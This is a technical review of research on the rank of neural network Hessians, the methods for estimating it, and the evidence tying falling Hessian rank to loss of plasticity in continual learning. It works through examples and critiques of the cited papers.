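Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, give formulas for the exact rank in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with no non-linear function in between. Let r be the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, K the number of outputs, L the number of weight matrices and h the total number of hidden units. Let q be the smallest of r, K and the widths of the hidden layers. If every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, then

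rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix = q(r + K − q)

rank of the Hessian before training = 2qh − Lq² + q(r + K)

They proved the first formula. For the second, they proved a slightly higher upper bound and found in experiments that the formula itself holds exactly.

For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and 2 outputs has 100 + 100 + 20 = 220 parameters, and q is 2. Its Gauss-Newton matrix has rank 2 × (10 + 2 − 2) = 20, because the whole network is equivalent to one 2×10 matrix, whose 20 entries can change independently. The Hessian has rank 80 − 12 + 24 = 92, and the proven bound is 96.

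Doubling both hidden layers to 20 units raises the parameter count to 640. The Hessian's rank rises only to 172, and the Gauss-Newton rank stays at 20. In general, the number of parameters grows quadratically with width, but the Hessian's rank grows linearly.

As a linear network approaches its best fit, the remainder goes to zero. In the example, this lowers the Hessian's rank from 92 to 20, while every weight matrix can keep its full rank. A falling Hessian rank within a single task is therefore not a sign of damage.

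Singh and colleagues tested the formulas on complete Hessians computed in high precision, so they had to shrink each image to 64 values. In non-linear networks, many tiny eigenvalues raise the exact rank. The formula for linear networks still gave a good count of the important directions. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only that many directions reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%.

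The loss of a ReLU network is exactly flat along some directions in weight space, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. For networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues prove under mild conditions that the Hessian at a minimum has at least one flat direction for each active hidden unit.

### Hessian-vector products and the Lanczos method

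For larger networks the full matrix is out of reach. VGG11's Hessian would take up about 3,000 terabytes at four bytes per entry. But a program can multiply the Hessian H by a direction v without ever building H, because the product is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Two gradients are enough for an approximation:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

where L is the loss, θ the parameters and ε a small step. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev needed about nine seconds per product on eight graphics processors, with a batch of 64 texts.

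The Lanczos method turns these products into eigenvalue estimates:

1. Choose a random direction of length 1.
2. Multiply it by H, and subtract the parts of the result that lie along the current and previous directions.
3. Scale what is left to length 1, and use it as the next direction.
4. After m rounds, put the recorded overlaps and lengths into an m by m matrix, and compute its eigenvalues.

The largest and smallest of these m values soon come close to the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. Each value has a weight, computed from its eigenvector in the small matrix, that estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near it. Blurring the values slightly and averaging over several random starting vectors gives a smooth estimate of the whole spectrum.

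Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 rounds. On a network with 15,910 parameters, where they could also compute the exact eigenvalues, the area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, out of a total area of 1. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a single random start took about half as long as training the network. They also had to store all 90 directions, each as large as the model. Papyan kept only three at a time, which produced "ghost" eigenvalues, false duplicates of ones already found.

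The step ε is another source of error. If it is too large, the curvature changes along the way, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. For Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, but with steps of 0.00001 or 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much data made no meaningful difference.

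The main weakness for measuring rank is in the bulk of the spectrum. An area of 0.0012 is tiny on a plot, but in a network with 28 million parameters it would amount to more than 10,000 misplaced eigenvalues. The blurring also merges the smallest eigenvalues with zero. Lewandowski and colleagues reject Lanczos methods because these methods find the extreme eigenvalues efficiently but not those in the middle of the spectrum, which can decide the rank.

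Stable rank avoids the difficulty because a few dozen Hessian-vector products can give a usable estimate. If each entry of a vector v is +1 or −1 at random, the average squared length of Hv equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the Lanczos method supplies the largest of these squares. Effective rank and threshold rank have no such shortcut. Finding the leading directions themselves takes more products, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of directions, as Kiselev and Grabovoy note.

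### Per-example gradients

In their experiments on loss of plasticity, Lewandowski and colleagues estimate the Hessian's rank from gradients alone. They compute the gradient of the loss separately for each of M examples and make these gradients the columns of a matrix G. They then use GGᵀ, which has one row and one column per parameter, in place of the Hessian.

The large matrix GGᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the reversed product GᵀG, which is only M by M, so there is no need to build the large one. If GᵀGu = λu with λ ≠ 0, multiplying by G gives GGᵀ(Gu) = λ(Gu), so Gu is an eigenvector of GGᵀ with the same eigenvalue. This requires computing M gradients, the inner products between them, and the eigenvalues of an M by M matrix. Unlike the Lanczos method, it gives the complete spectrum of the stand-in, including the middle.

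The estimated rank also cannot exceed M, because M gradients span at most M directions. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the estimate is too low and report it as a share of its maximum, since they care about relative changes. But dividing by the maximum does not remove this limit. If the true rank fell from 50,000 to 5,000, an estimate from 500 examples could stay close to 500 throughout. The share also depends on M. If a network's gradients spanned only ten directions, the share would be 10% with 100 examples and 1% with 1,000.

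A more basic objection is to the stand-in itself, the empirical Fisher matrix. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles argued in 2019 that optimisation methods should not use it in place of the Hessian because, in Lewandowski and colleagues' summary, it is not guaranteed to capture the Hessian's curvature. With one output, each example contributes (ℓ')² ∇f ∇fᵀ to the empirical Fisher matrix, but ℓ'' ∇f ∇fᵀ to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Under squared error, an example that the network fits perfectly therefore adds nothing to the empirical Fisher matrix, and a few badly fitted examples can dominate it.

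Lewandowski and colleagues reply that a direction without curvature is orthogonal to all the per-example gradients, so it is flat in their matrix too. This does not hold in general for the exact Hessian. For the two-weight network at w₁ = w₂ = 1 with a target of 3, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the flat direction is the one in which both weights increase equally. The gradient, (−2, −2), lies along this direction. Both matrices have rank 1, but the estimate's only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which the Hessian has no curvature.

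Their better argument is an experiment in which they shrank the images of handwritten digits enough to compute the network's exact Hessian at the start of each task, then compared its relative rank with three estimates. The estimate from the empirical Fisher matrix was especially accurate over the first few tasks. It became less accurate as the network lost plasticity, but still followed the overall trend. This supports using it to track changes in small networks of this kind, but doesn't show that it would work for a much larger network, where M is a far smaller fraction of the number of parameters.

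Prakash and colleagues describe a related matrix without the weighting by errors. They weight the Gram matrix by the curvature of the loss and prove that the result has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix. It has one row for each combination of example and output, so 1,000 images in ten classes require a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix. It still leaves out the remainder.

### Layerwise Kronecker factors

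Optimisers such as K-FAC and Shampoo need an approximation of the curvature matrix that they can store and invert during training. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that these optimisers ignore curvature between layers and treat each layer's block of the matrix as a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. In K-FAC, one factor describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.

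This form makes rank easy to compute, because the singular values of a Kronecker product come from multiplying each singular value of one factor by each singular value of the other. A block's stable rank is therefore the product of its factors' stable ranks, and the same rule holds for effective rank. If the factors have effective ranks of 50 and 4, the block has an effective rank of 200. Prakash and colleagues use the factorisation to argue for keeping the effective rank of a layer's activations high, since the activations determine one factor.

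Leaving out the curvature between layers reduces accuracy. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by random directions, with and without this curvature, and found that omitting it caused an average relative error of 0.94. For random directions, an error of this size means that close to 90% of the Hessian's sum of squared entries, which is the numerator of the stable rank, lies outside the layers' own blocks. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the error was 1.21. Omitting the terms between layers should not produce an average error above 1 for random directions, so part of that figure is probably numerical noise.

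Ignoring the links between layers can also make the estimated rank too high. The table compares the rank of the two-weight network's Hessian with the rank each approximation gives, with each weight treated as a layer.

| Weights and target | Exact Hessian | Gauss-Newton | Per-example gradients | Layerwise blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1, target 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both 1, target 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
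| Both 1, target 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both 0, target 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the target switches from 1 to 2, only the ranks of the exact Hessian and the per-example gradients increase. In the last row, all three approximations have rank zero, although the exact Hessian has two directions of curvature. Zero is still the better guide to learning there, because gradient descent cannot move the weights.

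## Why might a network with few curvature directions struggle with a new task?

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute loss of plasticity to a loss of curvature directions, and Prakash and colleagues derive a mechanism that would explain this. In a simplified network, gradient descent reduces the error along each eigenvector of the Gram matrix at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue. If only a few eigenvalues are large, much of a new task's error may remain when training ends. The derivation is exact for the simplified network, but ordinary networks can also learn along directions with little or no curvature.

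### How each part of the error shrinks

Prakash and colleagues start from a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They fix its output weights and freeze which hidden units are active for each input, so the outputs depend linearly on the remaining weights.

Let r be the list of errors (outputs minus targets), and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Let J be the matrix of output gradients, with one row for each combination of example and output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then works as follows:

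1. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, so the weights change by −ηJᵀr.
2. The outputs change by J times this amount, or −ηJJᵀr.
3. JJᵀ is the Gram matrix G, so the new error is (I − ηG)r.

Each step multiplies the error component along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the components do not mix, and K steps multiply each one by (1 − ηλ)^K.

With a learning rate of 0.01, after 1,000 steps a component with eigenvalue 1 shrinks to about 0.00004 of its initial size, one with eigenvalue 0.1 to 0.37, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 to 0.90.

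Requiring a component to shrink to a fraction γ gives the budget-based cut-off for the epsilon-rank from the second section, which is approximately

−ln γ / (ηK)

For γ = 0.001 this is about 0.69, so only the first of the three components passes.

A higher learning rate lowers the cut-off, but the largest eigenvalue limits how high the learning rate can go. A component grows instead of shrinking if ηλ exceeds 2, and Prakash and colleagues assume that ηλ never exceeds 1. At the highest learning rate their assumption allows, the cut-off for 1,000 steps is about 0.7% of the largest eigenvalue. Shrinking all the eigenvalues by the same factor would therefore do no harm if the learning rate could rise to compensate, but a wide gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest would still slow learning.

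### What success requires

Suppose the network has learned a task once its loss is at most v. Prakash and colleagues call directions above the cut-off fast and those below it slow. Each slow component keeps more than a fraction γ of its size, and the loss depends on squares, so the slow directions keep at least γ² of their initial loss. If L₀ is the total initial loss and S is the share of it in slow directions, success requires γ²SL₀ ≤ v, or

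S ≤ v / (γ²L₀)

The fast directions must therefore hold at least a fraction 1 − v/(γ²L₀) of the initial loss. Prakash and colleagues print √(2v) where this derivation gives 2v, but the square root would make the condition depend on the units of the error.

Even the corrected condition is weak for small γ. Prakash and colleagues use γ = 0.001 in their experiment with the simplified network. If success means reducing the loss to 1% of its initial value, the condition is then S ≤ 10,000, which is always true because S is a share and cannot exceed 1. The condition can fail only if the loss has to fall by a factor of more than a million. They argue that the condition becomes practically impossible to meet as the number of fast directions falls, but this does not follow for the γ they use.

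With γ = 0.5, the same budget gives a cut-off of about 0.069, and S can be at most 4%. At least 96% of the initial loss must therefore lie along directions with eigenvalues above the cut-off.

The condition depends on how much of the error lies in the fast directions, and only indirectly on how many fast directions there are. The earlier network with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 has an epsilon-rank of 1 at the cut-off of 0.69, wherever the error lies. After 1,000 steps, 82% of the loss remains if the error lies entirely along the third eigenvector, 32% if it is spread evenly over all three, and about two billionths if it lies along the first.

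Counting directions works best when the new task's error has no preferred direction, for example because the targets are random. The fast directions' share of the loss then equals, on average, their share of all directions. For example, 100 fast directions out of 1,000 would hold about 10% of the loss.

### From errors to curvature

The Gram matrix JJᵀ describes how the outputs move. Under squared error, the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues because reversing the product preserves them, as with the per-example gradients in the previous section. If u is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue, Jᵀu is the matching eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and changing the weights along Jᵀu moves the outputs along u. Each output direction in which the error can shrink is therefore paired with a weight direction whose Gauss-Newton curvature equals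 the Gram eigenvalue.

In the two-weight network from the first section, with both weights at 1, J is (1, 1). The Gram matrix is the single number 2, and the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the target switches to 2, the linear theory predicts that one step of size 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.8 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.32. The actual loss is 0.312, slightly lower because the network is not quite linear.

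Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, requires another approximation. Its gradient with respect to the network's scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, and its second derivatives form a matrix C. With two classes and one score, C is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. Near scores at which this gradient is zero, a small deviation δ produces a gradient of about Cδ. Each step therefore changes δ to (I − ηGC)δ. In terms of the weighted error e = C^(1/2)δ, the step becomes

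e → (I − ηC^(1/2)GC^(1/2))e

The weighted error follows the same rule as before, with the loss-weighted Gram matrix in place of G. If A = C^(1/2)J, this matrix is AAᵀ and the Gauss-Newton matrix is AᵀA, so they share their nonzero eigenvalues. However, the approximation is valid only close to the chosen scores, and at the start of a new task the network's scores may be far from any that fit the task.

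### How features limit curvature

A layer whose inputs vary in few directions can have only a few curvature directions. For one example, let a be the list of inputs to a layer, and let d be the gradient of one network output with respect to the values the layer produces. The gradient of that output with respect to the layer's weights contains every product of an entry of a and an entry of d. Under squared error, the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the sum of the Kronecker products aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ over all examples and outputs. This gives the bound

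rank of the block ≤ rank of the inputs × rank of the output gradients

The bound also holds for cross-entropy, because C only reweights and mixes each example's output gradients. If the inputs span five directions and the output gradients span ten, a layer with a million weights has at most 50 Gauss-Newton curvature directions.

K-FAC, the layerwise approximation from the previous section, averages the input and gradient factors separately, which turns this bound into an equality. Prakash and colleagues rely on this equality when they argue for keeping feature rank high, but it can be far from true for the exact block. With ten examples and one output, if each example has its own input and gradient directions, the exact block has rank 10, while K-FAC gives it rank 100. High feature rank therefore doesn't guarantee more curvature in a layer, although low feature rank does limit it.

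The full Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus the remainder. By Weyl's inequality, adding the remainder can lower an eigenvalue by no more than the remainder's largest absolute eigenvalue. A Gauss-Newton eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore guarantees positive curvature in the Hessian only if the remainder's largest absolute eigenvalue is below 0.5. Papyan found remainders much larger than the Gauss-Newton matrix late in training, and for such networks the inequality does not guarantee any positive curvature.

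Prakash and colleagues add an L2 penalty to close this gap. A penalty of c times the sum of the squared weights raises every Hessian eigenvalue by 2c, but the extra curvature only pulls the weights towards zero. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the outputs, the penalty raises the Hessian's rank there without helping the network fit anything. If the penalty helps, it must do so in another way, perhaps by stopping the weights and outputs from growing too large.

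### Flat directions that still allow learning

Under squared error, gradient descent initially can't use a direction with zero Gauss-Newton curvature. The curvature along a direction v is the squared length of Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters and Jv is the rate at which the outputs change along v. If Jv is zero, the gradient along v is zero too. The full Hessian can be flat along v for other reasons.

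*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) gives the example loss γx₁²/2 − x₂, where γ is a positive constant. The Hessian has rank 1, with curvature only along x₁. Once x₁ reaches zero, the loss can decrease further only along x₂, which has a constant slope but no curvature.

The same happens in the two-weight network when both weights are 1 and the target is 3. The gradient then lies along the Hessian's flat direction, and one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the loss from 2 to about 1.22.

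With cross-entropy, confident but wrong predictions produce flat directions with large gradients. Suppose a two-class network has one example, an output gradient of length 1, and a score of −10 for the correct class. The predicted probability of that class is about 0.000045, and so is the curvature. Applied literally, the linear theory predicts almost no progress in 1,000 steps of size 0.01. But the loss gradient is almost 1, and the loss falls from 10 to about 1. From a score of −100, the same steps would only reduce the loss from 100 to 90. The curvature is close to zero in both cases, but the score has much further to move in the second.

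In Prakash and colleagues' experiment with the simplified network, each new task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. They prove that shuffling does not change the expected Gram matrix of a very wide network, because it preserves the inner products between images and the random initial weights have the same distribution for every pixel. Training cannot change J either, because J depends only on the inputs and on frozen quantities. The epsilon-rank of the unweighted Gram matrix stayed fairly flat, while the epsilon-rank of the loss-weighted matrix fell along with accuracy. The fall must therefore come from C, which shrinks as predictions become more confident. In this experiment, at least, the outputs still responded to the weights about as much as before, and the network may have had trouble because it had to undo large, confident scores.

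The gradients of ordinary networks also change during learning. If both weights of the two-weight network start at 0.1 and the target is 1, the only nonzero Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is 0.02. The linear theory predicts that 82% of the error remains after 100 steps of size 0.1, but less than a millionth remains because the output responds more strongly to each weight as the other grows. The Hessian's eigenvalue along this path starts at −0.97, so the slope gets steeper as the weights move. An epsilon-rank that counts only positive eigenvalues excludes this direction.

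The derivation therefore shows what a given Gram matrix implies for a short period of training in which the gradients hardly change. It does not explain why training on earlier tasks would shrink the eigenvalues. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim about ordinary networks rests on experiments.

### Does training happen in the top subspace?

If training used only the few directions with outlier Hessian eigenvalues, a network could lose the curvature in all other directions without much harm. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) gave evidence that seemed to support this.

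Gur-Ari and colleagues measured what fraction of the gradient's squared length lay in the top subspace, which is spanned by as many leading Hessian eigenvectors as there are classes. This fraction rose close to 1 soon after training began in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and ResNet-18. The top subspace also changed little over hundreds of steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors drifted quickly. They reasoned that a step using only the gradient's component in the top subspace should reduce the loss about as much as a full step, if the loss is roughly linear over the step.

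Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top subspace. When they then restricted each update to that subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each update in that subspace, leaving only the part in the bulk, training worked as well as before. They made these changes when a convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy, so the networks had not simply finished learning.

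Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss of ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly along x even though x accounts for only 29% of the loss. Random noise keeps pushing x away from zero, and the steep curvature turns each small displacement into a large gradient. Most of each update therefore corrects x, while lasting progress comes from small movements along y.

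The alignment with the top subspace quickly disappeared after a switch from SGD to gradients computed on all the training data, which have no minibatch noise. With a large learning rate, the alignment appeared even without noise, because the weights bounced back and forth along the steepest directions. In that case, too, it was movement in the bulk directions that reduced the loss.

Later experiments mostly support Song and colleagues but suggest that the top subspace matters more than they thought. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *BSFA* (2025), tripling the bulk part of each update sped up a small transformer's training, while enlarging the top part mainly caused spikes in the loss. Tripling both made training diverge. An optimiser based on this difference trained language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard optimiser.

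In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) removed the part of each update in the top subspace, starting from the first step. On a small set of photographs, removing ten directions at a learning rate of 0.01 gave about 39% test accuracy, close to SGD's 39.7%. At a learning rate of 0.1, removing 20 directions reduced accuracy to between 20% and 33%, compared with 40.8% for SGD. Without updates in the top subspace, the largest eigenvalues kept growing until training became unstable. Updates in the top subspace also reduced the loss during the first 50 or so steps, and giving them more weight produced the best test accuracy. The top subspace therefore matters for stability and generalisation even where it does little to reduce the training loss.

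The stability of the top subspace is also less general than it first appeared. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that successive subspaces may look alike only because the weights have hardly moved. When they divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights had moved, two of three small networks had a stable subspace whose dimension was one less than the number of classes. In the third, a convolutional network with batch normalisation, the subspace was not stable, although successive subspaces overlapped almost completely.

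*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that SGD makes no progress when restricted to a "bulk" subspace. This subspace comes from a matrix that describes how the final weights depend on the initial ones, not from the Hessian, so the result does not contradict the findings that the Hessian's bulk is important.

In language models, low curvature can reflect predictable text. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) analyses an artificial language in which each city is followed by a name. At the minimum of the loss, the average curvature for each city equals the uncertainty about which name comes next. If a model has learned that one name almost always follows a city, its loss is therefore nearly flat for that city, and a low Hessian rank there need not mean that the model has lost capacity.

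These experiments involve learning a single task, so they do not test whether losing the bulk causes loss of plasticity. They do suggest which rank measures could detect such a loss. In Song and colleagues' example, 20,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 remove about 86% of the error along y. If the curvature along y were 0.01 instead of 1, the same steps would remove only 2%. The stable rank and effective rank are close to 1 in both cases because the steep direction dominates them. The epsilon-rank drops from 2 to 1 if the cut-off is the curvature needed to halve the error in that many steps (about 0.35), but it is 1 in both cases if the cut-off is the curvature needed to reduce the error to a thousandth (about 3.5).

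## Does Hessian rank fall when networks stop learning new tasks?

In most experiments that measure both, the Hessian's rank falls as a network loses its ability to learn new tasks. Exceptions include a network whose estimated rank stayed high while its accuracy fell to chance. Most of the evidence is correlational, and the training methods that keep the rank high also change other properties of the network.

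### Where earlier explanations fail

Lewandowski and colleagues first looked for cases of plasticity loss that earlier explanations could not account for. They took 1,280 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shuffled the labels, and trained networks to memorise them for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Then they reshuffled the labels and continued training from the same weights. They measured plasticity by the error at the end of each task, because the average error over a task can rise merely from larger errors just after the labels change.

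They compared four activation functions, with 30 runs of each:

- ReLU
- leaky ReLU, which passes on negative inputs at a reduced size instead of blocking them
- tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1
- the identity, which makes the whole network linear

A linear network can solve these tasks because a linear classifier for MNIST has 7,840 weights, far more than the number of images. The ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks learned the first few tasks well, but their errors then rose above the linear network's. The tanh and linear networks' errors stayed low.

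Each of four proposed explanations failed for at least one of these networks.

| Proposed sign of lost plasticity | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Weight updates shrink | They grew in the leaky-ReLU network, which lost plasticity |
| More units become dormant | Dormancy rose with the error under ReLU but did not explain the loss under leaky ReLU |
| Feature rank falls | It fell early on in the tanh network, which kept its plasticity |
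| Weights grow | They kept growing in the linear network, which kept its plasticity, and levelled off in the ReLU network, which did not |

Lewandowski and colleagues also intervened on feature rank by training a leaky-ReLU network with a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of its features. Feature rank rose between the fifth and tenth tasks, but so did the error, so raising feature rank was not enough to preserve plasticity.

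The Hessian's threshold rank at the start of each task tracked plasticity loss better than feature rank did. When Lewandowski and colleagues extended the experiment to more tasks, the tanh network eventually lost plasticity too. Its Hessian rank fell, while its feature rank stayed constant.

### Larger benchmarks and larger networks

Lewandowski and colleagues then used four benchmarks on which other researchers had reported loss of plasticity:

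- **Random-label MNIST:** 51,200 images, with new random labels for each task.
- **Permuted MNIST:** the labels stay the same, but each task rearranges the pixels of every image in a new way.
- **Random-label CIFAR-10:** 38,400 small colour photographs, with new random labels for each task.
- **Continual ImageNet:** 500 tasks, each of which is to tell two kinds of object apart. No kind appears in more than one task.

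On these benchmarks, the non-linear networks tended to lose plasticity as their Hessian rank fell. On random-label MNIST, all of them lost both. The linear network could not memorise so many labels, and its error started high but did not rise. The leaky ReLU network kept its plasticity for longer than the ReLU network, but it never regained the curvature directions it had lost.

Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest why the leaky-ReLU network's updates grew as it lost plasticity. At the start of each task, they measured how closely the gradient aligned with its product with the Hessian, after removing the Hessian's small singular values. The alignment was weaker with leaky ReLU than with ReLU or tanh. They conclude that the leaky-ReLU network's updates spread over more directions, including many outside the shrinking top subspace. Updates can therefore be large even when the loss curves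 in few directions.

Making the network wider or deeper delayed the loss of plasticity and slightly lowered the error at which performance levelled off, but did not prevent the loss. ResNet18, trained on random-label CIFAR-10 for only 20 epochs per task, improved over the first few tasks before its error rose and its Hessian rank fell. Training longer on each task did not prevent the loss of plasticity either. On random-label MNIST, it occurred somewhat later with 400 epochs per task than with 25.

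All of these results are correlational. Lewandowski and colleagues varied the activation function, network size and task length, and measured both rank and error as outcomes. They acknowledge that they do not know why networks lose curvature directions.

### A penalty that lets weights trade places

Their interventions were regularisers, which are penalties added to the loss. An existing method, regenerative regularisation, penalises each weight for moving away from its initial value. Lewandowski and colleagues proposed a looser version, the Wasserstein regulariser. It sorts each layer's current and initial weights separately, then penalises the squared differences between the two sorted lists.

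Suppose a layer has two weights that start at 0.1 and −0.2 and end at −0.2 and 0.1. The regenerative penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, before multiplying by its strength. The Wasserstein penalty is zero because the sorted lists are the same. The Wasserstein penalty therefore lets individual weights move far as long as the layer's distribution of weights stays close to the initial one.

Both regularisers preserved plasticity and Hessian rank. They reached similar errors on the two MNIST benchmarks, and the Wasserstein regulariser had the lowest error on random-label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. It was also less sensitive to penalty strength. Feature rank often fell in regularised networks that kept learning, which is further evidence against falling feature rank as a general explanation for plasticity loss.

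These experiments show that the regularisers help, but not that the networks kept learning because their Hessian rank stayed high. The regularisers also limit the size of the weights and how far training can move them, and either effect could preserve both plasticity and rank without one causing the other.

### Epsilon-rank and accuracy

Prakash and colleagues make the stronger claim that "spectral collapse", the disappearance of most of the Hessian's sizeable eigenvalues, drives loss of plasticity. In the 1,000-unit-wide linearised network from the previous section, accuracy and the epsilon-rank of the loss-weighted Gram matrix fell together.

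They then trained an ordinary convolutional network on 2,000 two-class tasks from Continual ImageNet, for 20 epochs each. They used the Lanczos method to estimate the Hessian's spectrum at the start of a task and calculated the share of eigenvalues above 0.03. Tasks that started with a larger share tended to end with higher test accuracy. With ordinary training, the spectrum still had a broad bulk of positive eigenvalues at task 100, but the bulk had collapsed by task 1,400.

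Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the Hessian rank collapses before the network fails to learn. But they measure rank at the start of a task and accuracy at its end, so the timing of the measurements partly determines this order. Whatever damaged the weights during earlier tasks could have caused both the collapse and the failure. A decline in test accuracy may also reflect poorer generalisation rather than lost trainability.

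They found the same positive relation on permuted MNIST, where they trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on 800 tasks. In a network with an L2 penalty on its weights, accuracy fell by only about 1%, but the range of eigenvalues was still narrower than in networks whose accuracy did not fall. They fixed the learning rate at 0.01 in this experiment to make loss of plasticity easier to see, because lower rates produced only marginal differences.

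The relation was weaker on Incremental CIFAR, which starts with 5 classes of photographs and adds 5 more for each task until there are 100. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design. They computed the Hessian on all the classes introduced so far, and the share of these that are new falls from half at the start of the second task to 5 out of 100 at the start of the last. By then, the Hessian mostly describes a solution the network has already found, where low rank is normal. Because the tasks also get harder, they measured success relative to a freshly initialised network.

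The relation was clearer when they plotted only the first ten tasks. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that the data used to compute a Hessian affect its meaning. But they chose this subset after the full set gave an unclear result, so it provides weaker evidence than the other two benchmarks. The unclear result on the full set also means that epsilon-rank computed on all the data is a poor warning sign for a network that adds a little new material to a lot of old material.

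Bekal and colleagues report a similar correlation for different architectures, using the entropy-based effective rank of the Hessian. In what they call a preliminary analysis, models that kept a higher rank across tasks tended to keep their plasticity. Their main model predicts a label by combining the labels of stored examples, with weights that a network computes. It can therefore adapt to a new task by using new examples, even if its parameters hardly change. That could explain its steady accuracy even if Hessian rank plays no role.

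### Raising feature rank alone did not work

Prakash and colleagues compared seven training methods on the three image benchmarks and on Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot must keep walking as the ground's friction changes. Their own method, L2-ER, combines an L2 penalty with a reward for high effective rank of each layer's activations.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Where it lost plasticity |
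|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | All four benchmarks |
| Effective-rank reward | A reward for high feature rank | All four benchmarks |
| L2 penalty | A penalty on large weights | Continual ImageNet |
| L2-ER | Both the reward and the L2 penalty | None |
| Continual backpropagation | Reinitialises units that contribute little | Incremental CIFAR |
| Layer normalisation with L2 | Rescales each layer's values and penalises large weights | Permuted MNIST |
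| Spectral regularisation | Keeps each weight matrix's largest singular value near a target | Incremental CIFAR |

The feature-rank reward alone failed on every benchmark, although Prakash and colleagues had derived it from an approximation of the Hessian. This agrees with what Lewandowski and colleagues found when they penalised low feature rank. The L2 penalty alone worked on three of the four benchmarks, so it probably accounts for much of the combined method's success.

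The effective-rank reward seems to help on Continual ImageNet, where only the combination of the reward and the L2 penalty (L2-ER) worked. But the two networks also differed in learning rate. After tuning, Prakash and colleagues used 0.001 for L2-ER and 0.0001 for the L2 penalty alone.

In one run on Continual ImageNet, contrary to the average result, a network trained with only the effective-rank reward kept learning, and its Hessian kept a wide spectrum. This fits the proposed link between curvature and plasticity, but the difference between runs shows that the reward does not reliably preserve either plasticity or a wide spectrum. Prakash and colleagues count the L2 penalty as a failure on this benchmark when they compare accuracy, but list it among the methods that preserved plasticity when they compare spectra. It is therefore unclear whether the Hessian spectrum collapsed when the penalty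 failed.

The experimental comparison of training methods gives good evidence that some preserve plasticity better than others, but only indirect evidence about the Hessian, because none of the methods changes the Hessian's rank alone. An L2 penalty, for instance, also limits how confident a network's predictions become.

### High rank without learning

*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) reports a network that stopped learning even though it kept its curvature directions, which is evidence that losing them is not the only cause of lost plasticity. Lewandowski also led the earlier work on curvature directions.

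In one experiment, small networks trained on 40 random-label tasks, using 21,000 MNIST images and 250 epochs per task. With an L2 penalty, the estimated Hessian rank stayed high, but accuracy fell to about 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes. With the Wasserstein regulariser, the rank was similarly stable, but accuracy stayed at about 0.65. Hessian rank therefore did not indicate which networks could still learn in this experiment.

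Baveja and colleagues found similar counterexamples for other indicators. They compared two leaky-ReLU networks, one that passed on 70% of each negative input and one that passed on 30%. The weights and the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew in both, but only the 70% network catastrophically lost trainability. In another comparison, the gradient shrank faster in the network that kept learning than in the one that failed.

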